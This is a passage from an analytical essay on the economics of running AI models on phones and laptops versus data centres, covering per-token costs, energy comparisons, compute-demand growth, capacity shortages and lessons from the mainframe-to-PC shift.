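| Laptop already owned, electricity only | $0.017 |
| Cloud, August 2025 | $0.138 |
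| $2,500 laptop, writing day and night | $0.28 |
| $2,500 laptop, writing an hour a day | $6.36 |
| $2,500 laptop, 30 answers a day | $152 |

Even a laptop generating tokens continuously costs twice as much per token as the cloud. The gap is probably wider now, because the cloud price of a given level of performance has kept falling. The cloud price also does not appear to be below cost. If an H200 rented for $3 an hour and reached the 8,500 tokens a second calculated above, the rent would be about 10 cents per million tokens.

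For someone who bought the laptop for other work, the $2,500 is already spent, so the choice is between 1.7 cents on the laptop and 13.8 cents in the cloud. The laptop is much cheaper, but few people would notice the saving. At 30 requests a day, each with 1,000 tokens of input, the cloud model would cost about $3.40 over three years. Privacy and offline use are much better reasons to run such a model at home.

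Many buyers need a new laptop anyway but have to pay extra for enough memory. If the extra memory costs $400, the owner would have to generate about 3.3 billion tokens to recover that cost at the August 2025 price, which would take more than eight hours of continuous generation a day for three years.

Local models seem cheap mainly in comparison with frontier models. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, a $2,500 laptop would pay for itself after 50 million tokens, or 139 hours of generating text. A developer who needs only a small model could save that money by running it on the laptop, but could save nearly as much by renting the same model in a data centre.

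Running a model on a phone also wears out the battery. By Guégain and Coignion's figures, an iPhone 14 running an efficient 1-billion-parameter model would use about 5.4 full charges per million tokens. If the battery lasts 1,000 charges and a replacement costs $100, a million tokens use up 54 cents' worth of battery. That is about 40 times the cost of the electricity, and four times the cloud price for a model with eight times as many parameters. At 30 short answers a day, the phone would need about 30 extra charges a year, so a light user might never notice the wear.

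A glut of data centres would make the cloud cheaper still. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1,700 including Epoch AI's allowance for the rest of the data centre. If it generated half of the 8,500 tokens a second, its electricity would cost 1.7 cents per million tokens, the same as the laptop's. An owner with idle chips could cut prices until even people with suitable laptops would save almost nothing by running models on them.

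### Energy for the same model

Batching also gives data centres an advantage in energy use, although its size is uncertain. Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared an M4 Max desktop with two data-centre chips running the same models, one request at a time. They calculated accuracy per watt, which ignores how long an answer takes, and accuracy per joule, which counts all the energy used to produce the answer.

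| Data-centre chip | Lead in accuracy per watt | Lead in accuracy per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 1.4 times | 1.6 to 2.3 times |
| SambaNova SN40L | Up to 1.8 times | 6.5 to 7.4 times |

The earlier range of 1.4 to 7.4 combines accuracy per watt and accuracy per joule. Accuracy per joule is the better guide to an electricity bill, because a slow chip can draw little power and still use a lot of energy. For example, an iPhone 16 Pro got about seven times the accuracy per watt of workstation GPUs, but took more than half a minute per question.

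These comparisons leave out batching. In a separate test on the B200, batches of 64 produced 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule as single requests. Combining the two results for the 8-billion-parameter model gives a B200 with 64 users about 28 times the Mac's accuracy per joule.

That is probably too high, because the Mac's figures look wrong. Its scores imply that its graphics processor drew about 350 watts with the Qwen models, more than the B200 drew on single requests. But elsewhere the researchers give 145 watts as the lowest power rating among the desktop and server systems they tested, presumably the Mac's. At 145 watts, the Mac would have used about as much energy per question as the B200 did on single requests, and 11 times as much as the B200 did with 64 users. Adding Epoch AI's allowance for the rest of the data centre would reduce that 11-fold gap to between four- and fivefold.

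Guégain and Coignion found a smaller gap with phones. They measured battery drain on an iPhone 14 and a Pixel 8, and compared it with the energy use of a server with an Nvidia A100, a much older chip than the B200. With batches of 100 prompts, the server used 48% less energy per token than the iPhone and 65% less than the Pixel. On their assumptions about cooling, networking and charger losses, the iPhone would use roughly 1.4 times as much electricity as the data centre, and the Pixel about twice as much.

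Devices therefore seem to use more electricity than data centres to run the same model, by a factor that could be from under two to about five. A data centre serving a single user without batching may have no advantage.

### Savings from smaller models

Using a smaller model can save much more energy than moving the same model to a different chip. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80.2 million requests. In the baseline, Qwen3-235B answered all of them on H200 chips in batches of 16. In the alternative, a router sent requests that small models could handle to M4 Max machines, which ran four models with 4 to 20 billion parameters.

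| Router | Energy saved | Computing saved | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80.4% | 77.3% | 73.8% |
| Right 80% of the time | 64.3% | 61.8% | 59.0% |
| Right 60% of the time | 48.4% | 46.7% | 44.5% |

The researchers attribute the savings mainly to "the reduction in model size, not a hardware efficiency advantage". A data centre can run the same small models and batch requests from many users. A provider could therefore get most of this saving, and perhaps more, by routing easy questions to a small model on its own chips instead of to users' devices.

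In the cost column, the researchers used OpenRouter's cloud prices for the small models, with the smallest listed as free, rather than the cost of buying and running a Mac. The 59% is therefore what a customer would save by renting smaller models in the cloud.

The energy savings are less certain. The simulation gives a saving of 80.4% with a perfect router and 64.3% with a less accurate one, which is the perfect router's saving multiplied by 0.8. In the simulation, routing mistakes only send easy questions to the large model, which wastes energy but still produces a good answer. A real router would also send some hard questions to small models, and users would then get worse answers or ask again.

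The simulation also seems to count very little of the devices' electricity. The perfect router sends 19.3% of requests to the large model and uses 19.6% of the original energy. If those requests are about as demanding as the rest, only 0.3% of the original energy is left for the four-fifths of requests that the Macs answer. Nothing in the study's measurements suggests that a Mac is that efficient. The 64% saving is therefore better evidence of how much energy data centres would save than of the total saving across data centres and devices.

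### The claim that devices cut power use by 90%

Supporters of on-device AI often use a much simpler number. ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, repeats an estimate that small models on devices would cut AI's total power consumption by about 90%. Its source, the consultancy Access Partnership's *AI beyond data centers* (2025), gives the saving as "up to 90%" in the summary and "around 90%" in the main text.

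Access Partnership's endnote gives its source for this claim as Axios' *Moving AI compute to phones massively reduces power use, study finds* (2025), a news story about experiments that the University of California, Riverside ran in partnership with Qualcomm. Qualcomm makes chips for phones, so it gains if more AI runs on phones. Six models used 75–95% less power on phones with Qualcomm chips than in the cloud, though all six took longer to answer.

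Qualcomm's *Shifting AI inference from the cloud to your phone can reduce AI costs* (2025) names the researchers as Pengfei Li, Mohammad Islam and Shaolei Ren. They ran the same models on a Samsung Galaxy S24 and on Google Colab, a service for running programs on Google's servers, using Nvidia A100 or L4 chips. Qualcomm acknowledges that the study included few experiments and used "non-optimized cloud inference".

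Guégain and Coignion say the Riverside researchers compared the phone with a server that did not batch requests, as real services do. This matters because a large chip that answers one person at a time uses much of its power while waiting for memory.

In their own results, the server used about five times as much energy per token without batching as with it. The phones used roughly 45–60% less than the unbatched server but two to three times as much as the batched one. Even the 45–60% saving is well short of 90%. Differences in the phones, models or software might explain the rest of the gap.

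Access Partnership applies a saving of this size to the whole world. It estimates that data centres would need another 596 terawatt-hours of electricity to meet a shortage of AI computing in 2030, and that devices could cut this extra demand on the grid by 85%, or 507 terawatt-hours, about as much as South Korea generated in 2022. Devices would save that much only if they replaced data centres that run small models one request at a time, and no operator short of computing power would run them that way.

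Guégain and Coignion also object that the Riverside study leaves out battery wear and the emissions from making a phone. With these included, they estimate that generating a token on a phone causes five to seven times the emissions of generating one on a batched server, with manufacturing responsible for 84–87% of the phone's total. But their estimate spreads the emissions from making the whole phone over the life of its battery, which assumes that people always replace a phone when the battery wears out. If the owner would have bought a new phone after three years anyway, running AI on the old one adds little manufacturing, and most of the gap disappears.

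### The memory shortage

The price of a device also depends on what data centres buy. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make most of the world's memory chips. They can use their factories to make memory for phones and laptops or the faster kind that goes into data-centre GPUs. In late 2025, memory orders for AI data centres exceeded supply. Memory prices rose steeply, and some phone and computer makers raised their prices in turn. That December, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to supply larger customers in faster-growing markets.

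High memory prices hurt on-device AI more than most other uses of a laptop, because a better model usually needs more memory. Saad-Falcon and colleagues warn that a lasting rise in those prices could delay larger models on personal machines. If the rise added $300 to the price of the $2,500 laptop, the cost at an hour's writing a day would go from $6.36 to about $7.12 per million tokens. The memory shortage may be why Apple no longer lists the 512 GB Mac Studio that Leitch used, though Leitch gives no reason.

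Data centres pay more for memory too, but they can share it among users. If 64 people run the 8-billion-parameter model on their own laptops, they need 64 copies of it and half a gigabyte each for their conversations, or 288 GB in total. One H200 serving all 64 needs one copy and the same amount of memory for conversations, or 36 GB in total. The laptops' memory is also not used for AI for most of the day, although their owners can use it for other things.

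The data-centre boom raises the price of memory and so makes competing devices more expensive, which gives data centres some protection. That protection could disappear quickly. If companies cut their orders because they had built too many data centres, memory would become cheaper, and so would capable laptops and phones, just when data centres most needed customers.

### Who gains when the user pays

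A developer who puts a model on users' devices no longer pays for each answer. Suppose an app has a million users who each make the 30 daily requests described above. At the August 2025 price of Qwen3-8B, cloud computing would cost the developer about $3,100 a day, or $1.1 million a year. The same computing on users' devices would cost the developer almost nothing. The users would pay for the electricity and battery wear, and some would need a device with more memory.

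Phone-chip makers have promoted this advantage for years. In Axios' *AI will soon run directly on your phone* (2023), Qualcomm executive Alex Katouzian predicted that "cloud costs are going to skyrocket" and that app makers would respond by doing more on the device. Many companies' AI bills have grown, as he predicted, but the price of a given level of performance has fallen sharply since then, which weakens the incentive to move work onto devices. Qualcomm benefits either way if people buy more powerful phones to run AI.

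Companies that give AI away have the most to gain from running it on users' devices. Each request to a cloud model costs the provider money, whereas a request to a model on the user's phone costs it nothing further. Apple has another reason to prefer on-device AI, because a feature that needs more memory may persuade customers to buy a newer phone.

Total cost alone therefore won't determine where AI runs. A developer may choose the device even when a data centre could do the same work with less electricity and memory, because the developer would have to pay for the data centre, while users have already paid for their phones. Users may accept this readily, since charging a phone a few more times a month is much harder to notice than a subscription.

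## How much demand could leave data centres, and whether growth would replace it

If phones and laptops took over every task they can handle, data centres would probably lose less than a quarter of their computing demand. While demand is tripling every year, new work would replace a loss of that size in about three months. If demand were growing by only 20% a year, replacing it would take about a year and a half. Whether data centres would sit idle therefore depends at least as much on growth in demand as on what devices can do.

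### What the chips are used for

Epoch AI measures AI computing in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing speed. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers, which the last column compares with the 16 million.

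| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of running chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

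Together they used about 38% of the running chips, assuming chips take three months to install. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million chips were running and the share rises to 51%.

Much less is known about the rest. Google says about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Google's own models. Outside estimates for mid-2025 put about half of Meta's AI computing into recommendation systems, which choose the posts and adverts people see. Other chips run open-weight models, smaller developers' models, and models for images, video, biology and robotics. Epoch AI doesn't attempt to divide the remainder among these uses.

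Leading developers also use a great deal of computing for their own research. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing about evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D), which includes training and experiments. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). O'Reilly reports that companies that rent AI computing are expected to spend slightly more on inference than on training in 2026, at about $23 billion and $19 billion. That market is tiny compared with the hyperscalers' capital expenditure.

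Agents are now a larger source of inference demand than chat. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long agent sessions dominate the traffic of commercial AI services, and that business spending on OpenAI's agents overtook spending on ChatGPT in April.

| Use | What is known about its share | Could devices take it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training and experiments | About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025, most of Anthropic's in early 2026 | No |
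| Coding and other agents | Most commercial inference traffic | Little of it yet |
| Chat, writing and summaries | Unknown | Much of it |
| Recommending posts and adverts | About half of Meta's AI computing in mid-2025 | Very little |
| Images, video and speech | Unknown | Some, mainly speech |

Recommendation systems would be hard to move onto users' devices because they learn from the behaviour of millions of people and choose among posts and adverts that companies store centrally.

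### The displaced share

The displaced share, d, is the fraction of data-centre computing demand that moves to devices. These figures allow only a rough estimate, with several steps that are guesses:

1. The five developers use 38% of running chips. If half of that is inference, it makes up 19% of all AI computing.
2. Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which Epoch AI thinks may add up to 5%. That makes 24%.
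3. If agents account for half of this, chat, writing and similar requests account for 12%.
4. Suppose that easy requests to all other companies' models use another 8%. Easy requests then use 20% of AI computing.
5. If devices take 70% of that, d is 14%.

The 70% figure is generous, because it is close to the share of test questions that one good local model can answer, and those questions tend to need less computing than the rest.

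Losing customers could also lead an AI company to cut its R&D. In this example, the five developers and their cloud partners lose 35% of their inference. If the developers cut R&D by the same proportion, data centres lose another 7% of their work, and d rises to 21%. The developers would make that cut only if the users they lost had been paying. A company whose non-paying users moved to their phones would save money and could afford more experiments.

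Better small models could raise d further. If devices also took 70% of agents' work, and developers again cut R&D in proportion, d would be about 36%. For d to reach 50%, devices would have to take over work that there is little evidence they can do, or AI companies would have to cut R&D much more sharply than inference.

### How long growth takes to replace the loss

Suppose data centres have 1 unit of work and devices take a share d overnight. The remaining work is 1 − d. If it multiplies by g each year, it returns to its old level after t years, where:

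(1 − d) × gᵗ = 1

t = ln(1/(1 − d)) / ln(g)

For d = 14% and g = 3, this gives 0.151 ÷ 1.099 = 0.137 years, or about seven weeks. The table also includes an 80% loss, the figure Klement's argument would imply if every request used the same amount of computing.

| Displaced share | Demand triples each year | Demand grows 50% a year | Demand grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 7 weeks | 4 to 5 months | 10 months |
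| 50% | Under 8 months | 1.7 years | 3.8 years |
| 80% | 18 months | 4 years | 8.8 years |

In the meantime, the capacity that companies built for the lost work is idle. If data centres were exactly full beforehand and nobody adds chips, the total lost output is:

t − d / ln(g)

The wasted output is measured by how long all the chips together would take to produce it. If data centres lost 14% of demand and demand then tripled every year, they would waste less than four days of output. A 50% loss would waste about two months at the same growth rate, and almost 13 months if demand grew 20% a year. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years, so the last case would waste more than a sixth of a new server's working life.

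Companies are adding chips, however, and can't stop at once because they order them long in advance. If capacity multiplies by k each year, demand must catch up with a moving target, and the time becomes:

t = ln(1/(1 − d)) / ln(g/k)

If data centres lost half of their demand to devices, and the remaining demand grew tenfold a year while capacity grew 3.4-fold, growth would fill the gap in under eight months. If demand and capacity both tripled each year, data centres would return to their old level of work in under eight months, but half of their chips would stay idle because capacity would grow as fast as demand. If demand grew more slowly than capacity, the share of idle chips would rise until companies built less.

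Two other things would limit how much capacity falls idle. If data centres begin with more work than they can do, devices would first take on the excess. When demand exceeds capacity by 16%, for example, a 14% loss of demand leaves nothing idle. The loss would also be gradual, because people replace their phones and laptops over several years. Spread over three years, a 50% loss removes about 21% of remaining demand each year. Demand that would otherwise triple each year would still grow 2.4-fold, while demand that would otherwise grow by 20% a year would shrink by about 5%.

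### How fast supply and demand are growing

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold. Epoch AI measured supply by calculating how many tokens 48,000 Nvidia racks could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. The racks are of two types and make up about 40% of the world's AI computing.

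A rack can process one user's prompt while it writes another's answer, because processing a prompt mostly requires arithmetic and writing an answer mostly requires reading from memory. In theory, one of the older racks could write 640,000 tokens a second for users who each send 8,000 tokens and get back 1,000. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 real tests and lowered this estimate to 400,000, because chips rarely reach their top speed and lose time communicating with one another.

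Longer prompts sharply reduce total output. All the racks together could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts, which are common in long coding sessions. A shift from chat to agents could therefore use a lot of capacity even if the number of answers stayed the same.

Epoch AI used Google's traffic and the newsletter Exponential View's estimate for all AI providers as rough proxies for demand. Both have been growing about tenfold a year. Exponential View's estimate is about 5 billion tokens a second, which probably includes the tokens that models read as well as those they write. The table below converts it into written tokens for each prompt length, assuming 1,000-token answers.

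| Length of prompt | Tokens the racks could write per second | Tokens written per second in today's traffic | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 0.56 billion | 3% |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 0.19 billion | 3% |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 0.04 billion | 8% |

By this calculation, all the world's known traffic would occupy less than a tenth of these racks. The others aren't necessarily idle: many do R&D or run recommendation systems, companies need spare capacity for busy hours, and some popular models are several times as expensive to run as Kimi K2.6. But the current totals don't show a shortage, so the argument that one is coming has to depend on the difference in growth rates.

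Growth in tokens is also a poor measure of growth in computing, since a small model may need a hundredth as much computing per token as a large one. If the computing needed for an average token fell by two-thirds a year, tenfold annual growth in tokens would require only 3.3-fold growth in computing, which is about as fast as supply is growing. Some of the growth in tokens is also a response to AI becoming cheaper over the period.

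Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens software engineers might want. Apple reportedly lets some engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day, and Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. If every engineer who uses AI daily matched one of those companies, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion written tokens a second. The top of that range is eight times what the racks could produce with the longest prompts. Most employers can't afford to spend like Apple, so the estimate is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

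Supply for agents has turned out to be growing faster than Epoch AI assumed in May. Li combined chip sales with a new index of how well each chip runs AI models, and found that capacity for agents' work grew 4.6-fold in a year (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed (Li 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). If demand is growing tenfold a year, the ratio of demand to supply is rising 2.2-fold a year rather than 2.9-fold.

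Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that global AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. But Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If that continues, growth in total capacity will also slow to about 2.5-fold a year.

Data centres can't do more work than their chips allow, so even if demand is growing tenfold, the work they do can't grow much faster than chip supply for long. A sustained g of about three is therefore more realistic than ten.

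Even that rate can't continue indefinitely. OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their computing power about fourfold a year, partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI calculates that once they can't increase that share any further, keeping up this pace would require capital expenditure to more than double every year. It thinks that would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

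Anthropic's contracts also suggest slower growth. The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Nick Patience, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, estimates that $70 billion is due under its computing contracts over the next 12 months, only 1.75 times its current annual rate of spending. Because chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, that money might buy 2.3 times as much computing. Anthropic can still sign more contracts, but its current commitments are well below what another fourfold increase in spending would require.

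If devices take over easy work while demand is tripling, data centre owners may hardly notice. The same change in the early 2030s, after growth had slowed to 20% a year, would hurt them much more.

### How demand responds to falling prices

Cheaper AI adds to data centres' work only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin, Nadav Tadelis and Sida Peng, 2025) estimates that it is just above 1 in the short run. If efficiency rose 13-fold a year, an elasticity of 1.1 would raise the computing needed by 29% a year, and growth would need about seven months to replace the 14% that devices might take. An elasticity of 0.9 would reduce the computing needed by 23% a year, which is more than devices might take.

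A short-run estimate probably understates how much demand responds to lower prices. A company can send more requests to its existing software within days of a price cut, but it may need a year to design a product that was previously too expensive to run.

Estimates from a single marketplace can err in the other direction. When a model becomes cheaper, some of its new customers switch from rival models, so demand for that model grows by more than total demand does. This may help explain why Tunguz's OpenRouter figure of 6.8 is so high, since OpenRouter makes switching easy.

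Two sets of business data give figures in between. In Bain's 2025 data, token costs halved and use grew 5.5-fold. If lower costs caused all of that growth, the elasticity was ln(5.5) ÷ ln(2), or about 2.5. But models also improved during the year, and more companies heard about them. If use would have grown 2.75-fold even at unchanged prices, the elasticity was only 1.

The second set covers August and September 2026. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, says businesses' AI spending grew by 1.5% over the two months, after 42% in July. OpenAI and Anthropic had cut the prices they charge developers roughly in half. If the average price paid also halved, businesses must have used about twice as many tokens, which implies an elasticity of 1.0. If use would have grown by 20% without the price cuts, the elasticity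 is about 0.8.

This suggests that the response to price has weakened since 2025, though two months is a short period and many customers hadn't had time to build anything new. Anthropic estimated in its filing that price cuts had reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million.

Customers have also been paying less per token on average by choosing cheaper models. 22V Research (2026) reported in June that this was still pushing down an index of spending per token. In September the Chinese news site that published 李's article reported that the price had dropped below $1 per million tokens. The site also said Goldman Sachs thought rising volumes and collapsing prices were undermining the case for AI capital expenditure.

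Goldman's concern, like Marcus's argument about margins, applies first to companies that sell tokens. If the price of a token halves while the hourly rent for a chip rises 30%, an AI company needs 2.6 times as many tokens from each hour of chip time to keep the same margin. More efficient models and fuller batches can supply some of that increase.

### Signs of shortage

In March 2026, Anthropic began counting use during busy hours more heavily against its customers' limits. It had just run a promotion that doubled the limits at quieter times, according to The AI Economy's *Anthropic's Demand Problem Is a Good Problem—Until It Isn't* (2026). Outages followed, and Fortune (2026) reported in April that chip costs were rising across the industry. In an internal memo, the revenue chief of OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic and had reason to criticise it, called Anthropic's failure to secure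 enough computing power a "strategic misstep".

Hourly GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% by May, according to Epoch AI, which thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Rents rise when customers compete for too few chips, so this is better evidence of a shortage than a company's statement that it is short of capacity. The evidence is still imperfect because higher memory prices and interest rates also push rents up.

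Anthropic was still paying extra for computing in the autumn. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found $5.0 billion of short-term computing in one quarter's accounts. Anthropic buys this more expensive capacity when demand exceeds what its long-term contracts provide. The sum is about half of Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's spending on computing in the third quarter. *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* (Vaughan) reports that every server Anthropic could switch on sooner might be "wildly profitable", which would not be true if its existing servers were mostly idle.

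Short-term demand can also disappear quickly. Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX under two agreements that cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered. From early 2027, either side can end them with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic's own capacity arrives on time, SpaceX may have to find another customer for a very large number of chips.

In November, Futurum asked companies whether usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. Patience reports that 62% of companies using Anthropic's Claude said yes, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. The question covered both subscription allowances and capacity limits. A customer who uses up a cheap plan is limited by price, and there may be plenty of chips for anyone willing to pay more.

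### The Swerve index

The best-known evidence of spare capacity is a figure from Swerve Research Technologies that Jefferies used in its September report. Swerve calculates a congestion index from how long requests to Anthropic's servers wait in a queue. By this index, use of the servers in September was 26% below its peak in January and February, according to 李, who adds that the index can't be converted directly into revenue.

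A shorter queue can result from lower demand or from more servers. If utilisation fell by 26% between the peak and September, a 35% increase in capacity would have kept the total work done by Anthropic's servers about the same (1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35). Anthropic probably added far more. Epoch AI cites estimates that it had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and would have 5 to 6 by the end of 2026. If capacity doubled between the peak and September, the servers were doing 48% more work in September.

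Waiting times also exaggerate changes in utilisation. In the simplest model of a queue, with one server and requests arriving at random, the average wait is:

u / (1 − u) × the time one request takes

In a simple queue with one server, the average request waits nine times as long as it takes to answer when utilisation is 90%, and four times as long when it is 80%. If utilisation started at 90%, a 26% fall in waiting time would mean it had dropped only to about 87%. Real AI services have many servers and answer requests in batches, so these numbers wouldn't apply exactly, but waiting times are always very sensitive to utilisation when servers are nearly full. The meaning of the 26% figure depends heavily on how Swerve converts waiting times into use.

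Anthropic's limits may also have shortened the queue. If a customer puts off a job from the afternoon until the night, the servers do the same amount of work but the afternoon queue is shorter. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that Anthropic later relaxed some limits when it announced a large data-centre expansion, which suggests that new servers were relieving the pressure. Some customers may also have switched to OpenAI or to cheaper open-weight models in the cloud. Any of these changes would look the same in the index as a move to devices, and one company's queue is weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

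### Other reasons for idle chips

Chips can be idle for reasons unrelated to on-device AI. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. Buyers need time to install them. In May 2025, the neocloud CoreWeave said it took about three months to start earning money from hardware after receiving it, though it had reduced this to weeks by the end of the year.

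A chip can also be busy while running well below its top speed. When Epoch AI fitted its model to real tests, chips reached about 65% of their top speed for arithmetic and 30% for moving data. A company that reported either figure as utilisation would seem to have a lot of spare capacity, even if customers were waiting.

If a company buys its own AI server and employees use it eight hours a day, five days a week, it is in use for 40 of the week's 168 hours, or 24% of the time. A cloud provider can fill the other hours with customers in different time zones or with jobs that can wait until night. Low use of a company's own servers is therefore not a sign that staff have started using AI on their phones. It may lead the company to move the work back to a cloud data centre, where it pays only for the hours it uses.

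## What earlier shifts and gluts in computing and telecoms show

In the 1980s, personal computers took over work from large shared machines, much as phones and laptops might take AI work from data centres. Around 2000, telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre than they could use, even though internet traffic was doubling every year. Between 2010 and 2018, data centres increased their computing several-fold while using almost the same amount of electricity. Each episode left a record of what happened to the equipment, though none closely matches the AI boom.

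### Why big computers were better value

In the early 1950s Herbert Grosch, an American computer scientist, proposed a rule about the price of computing that became known as Grosch's law. The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) quotes the original wording, by which a computer must be a hundred times as fast to do each calculation at a tenth of the cost. That means a computer's power rises with the square of its price:

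P = k·C²

P is the computer's power, C is its price and k is a constant. The cost of one unit of computing is then:

C/P = 1/(k·C)

A machine that costs ten times as much therefore does each calculation at a tenth of the cost. If 100 offices each needed a $100,000 computer, they would spend $10 million buying them separately, but $1 million on one shared machine with 100 times the power.

Few customers could keep such a machine busy alone, so customers shared machines. With time-sharing, a computer switches rapidly between people at separate terminals, working on one person's problem while another is thinking or typing. In 1961 the computer scientist John McCarthy suggested that computing might one day be a public utility like the telephone system, and forecasts of a "computer utility" were common for the rest of the decade. The forecasts looked right for a while. *Economic Perspectives on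 the History of the Computer Time-Sharing Industry, 1965-1985* (Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz, 2008) describes time-sharing as a major part of the computer services industry until the early 1980s, when the personal computer made it obsolete.

The evidence for Grosch's law was weaker than its fame suggests. Early data seemed to confirm it, but The Shape of Code finds that the data for individual years don't fit it closely and that statistical errors affected some later studies.

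### How the microprocessor removed the advantage

Intel developed the microprocessor, a computer's processor on a single chip, between 1969 and 1971, according to *The Shaping of the Personal Computer* (Campbell-Kelly, 2014). By the mid-1980s, cheap chips had changed which computers were the best value. *Grosch's law re-revisited* (Ein-Dor, 1985) found that the law still held among computers of similar size and power but not between different groups. A big mainframe was still better value than a small mainframe, but not necessarily better value than a desktop machine. *Economies of scale in computing* (Mendelson, 1987) found no economies of scale at all. If that was right, the 100 offices would pay about as much for one large computer as for 100 small ones, and could choose whichever was more convenient.

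Grosch disagreed. In Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited*, he wrote that a $5,000 desktop box would run out of numbers to process in under a second, and would no longer be cheap once its owner had added disks, printers and software. His point about cost had some support. Peak and Azadmanesh (1997), in *Centralization/decentralization cycles in computing*, cite a 1995 study which estimated that desktop computing cost 2.8 times as much as mainframe computing. Other estimates put the full cost of a networked PC, including support, as high as $50,000 over five years.

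Companies bought PCs anyway, because a manager with a PC didn't have to wait for the computer department. On-device AI could likewise spread if people value having it to hand, even though a data centre can generate the same tokens for less.

Some manufacturers did not believe that customers would make this choice. In 1974 Dave Ahl of the minicomputer maker Digital Equipment Corporation proposed a personal version of one of its machines. The chief executive, Ken Olsen, turned it down, saying "The world is going time-sharing", according to Technics History's *The IBM PC, Part 2* (2026).

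### Whether the PC took work or created it

Peak and Azadmanesh compiled figures for American computer sales from 1960 onwards and adjusted them for inflation. Mainframe sales rose by about $650 million a year, in 1982 dollars, until 1972. From around 1976 to 1994 they fluctuated around a flat trend, with a peak in 1988 and a low in 1993. Sales of minicomputers, which were smaller shared machines, peaked in 1984 and then declined. Sales of microcomputers, mostly PCs, overtook both around 1990.

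Mainframe sales stayed level while PC sales soared, so most of the money Americans spent on PCs can't have come out of mainframe budgets. PCs wiped out time-sharing and the dedicated word processor, and they probably took much of the minicomputer's market. But much of what people did with PCs was new. About a fifth of microcomputer sales were to homes, and few households had ever rented time on a mainframe.

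Flat sales can still mean lost growth, however. If mainframe sales had kept rising by $650 million a year after 1976, they would have been nearly $12 billion a year higher by 1994. A manufacturer that had built factories for that growth would have had idle factories even if it had kept every existing customer. AI companies are now building for growth on a far larger scale, so a shortfall in new work could hurt them more than the loss of existing work.

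The PC can't have caused the whole loss, because mainframe growth stopped several years before companies began buying PCs in 1981–1983. Minicomputers, whose sales were growing fastest between 1976 and 1984, are a likelier cause of the early part. The data are also rough, since figures from different agencies could differ by 40%. They measure dollars rather than computing power, and as computing became cheaper, the same spending on mainframes bought more computing power every year.

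### Customers who waited

The worst years for mainframe makers came later, when companies began to link PCs to small central servers. This arrangement, called client/server computing, was meant to combine the power of a mainframe with the convenience of a PC. Bresnahan (1996) describes steep falls in the sales, profits and market value of companies selling large systems. IBM lost about $5 billion in 1992 and $8 billion in 1993, partly because of the cost of closing plants and cutting jobs.

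Yet few customers had switched when the trouble started. *The Competitive Crash in Large-Scale Commercial Computing* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1994) examined purchases at individual sites up to 1991 and found that many buyers had put off buying new mainframes while they waited for client/server systems to mature. This was enough to cut demand substantially. Waiting made sense because a large computer project was hard to undo. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Harumi Ito had earlier estimated that companies treated about four-fifths of a project's cost as money they could not recover, since nobody else would buy their custom software or reorganised procedures.

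A company that pays for AI by the token has no such reason to wait, because it can use the cloud today and switch when a good enough local model appears. But a company about to sign a three-year contract for computing might hesitate if it expects laptops to be able to do the job in 18 months. If many companies believe such a forecast, data centres could lose some business before the devices are good enough to do the work.

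IBM's customers also kept their mainframes on their own premises, so IBM suffered mainly from lost sales. Nvidia is in a similar position in the AI boom, while the hyperscalers own most of the machines that might stand idle.

### How work returned to central machines

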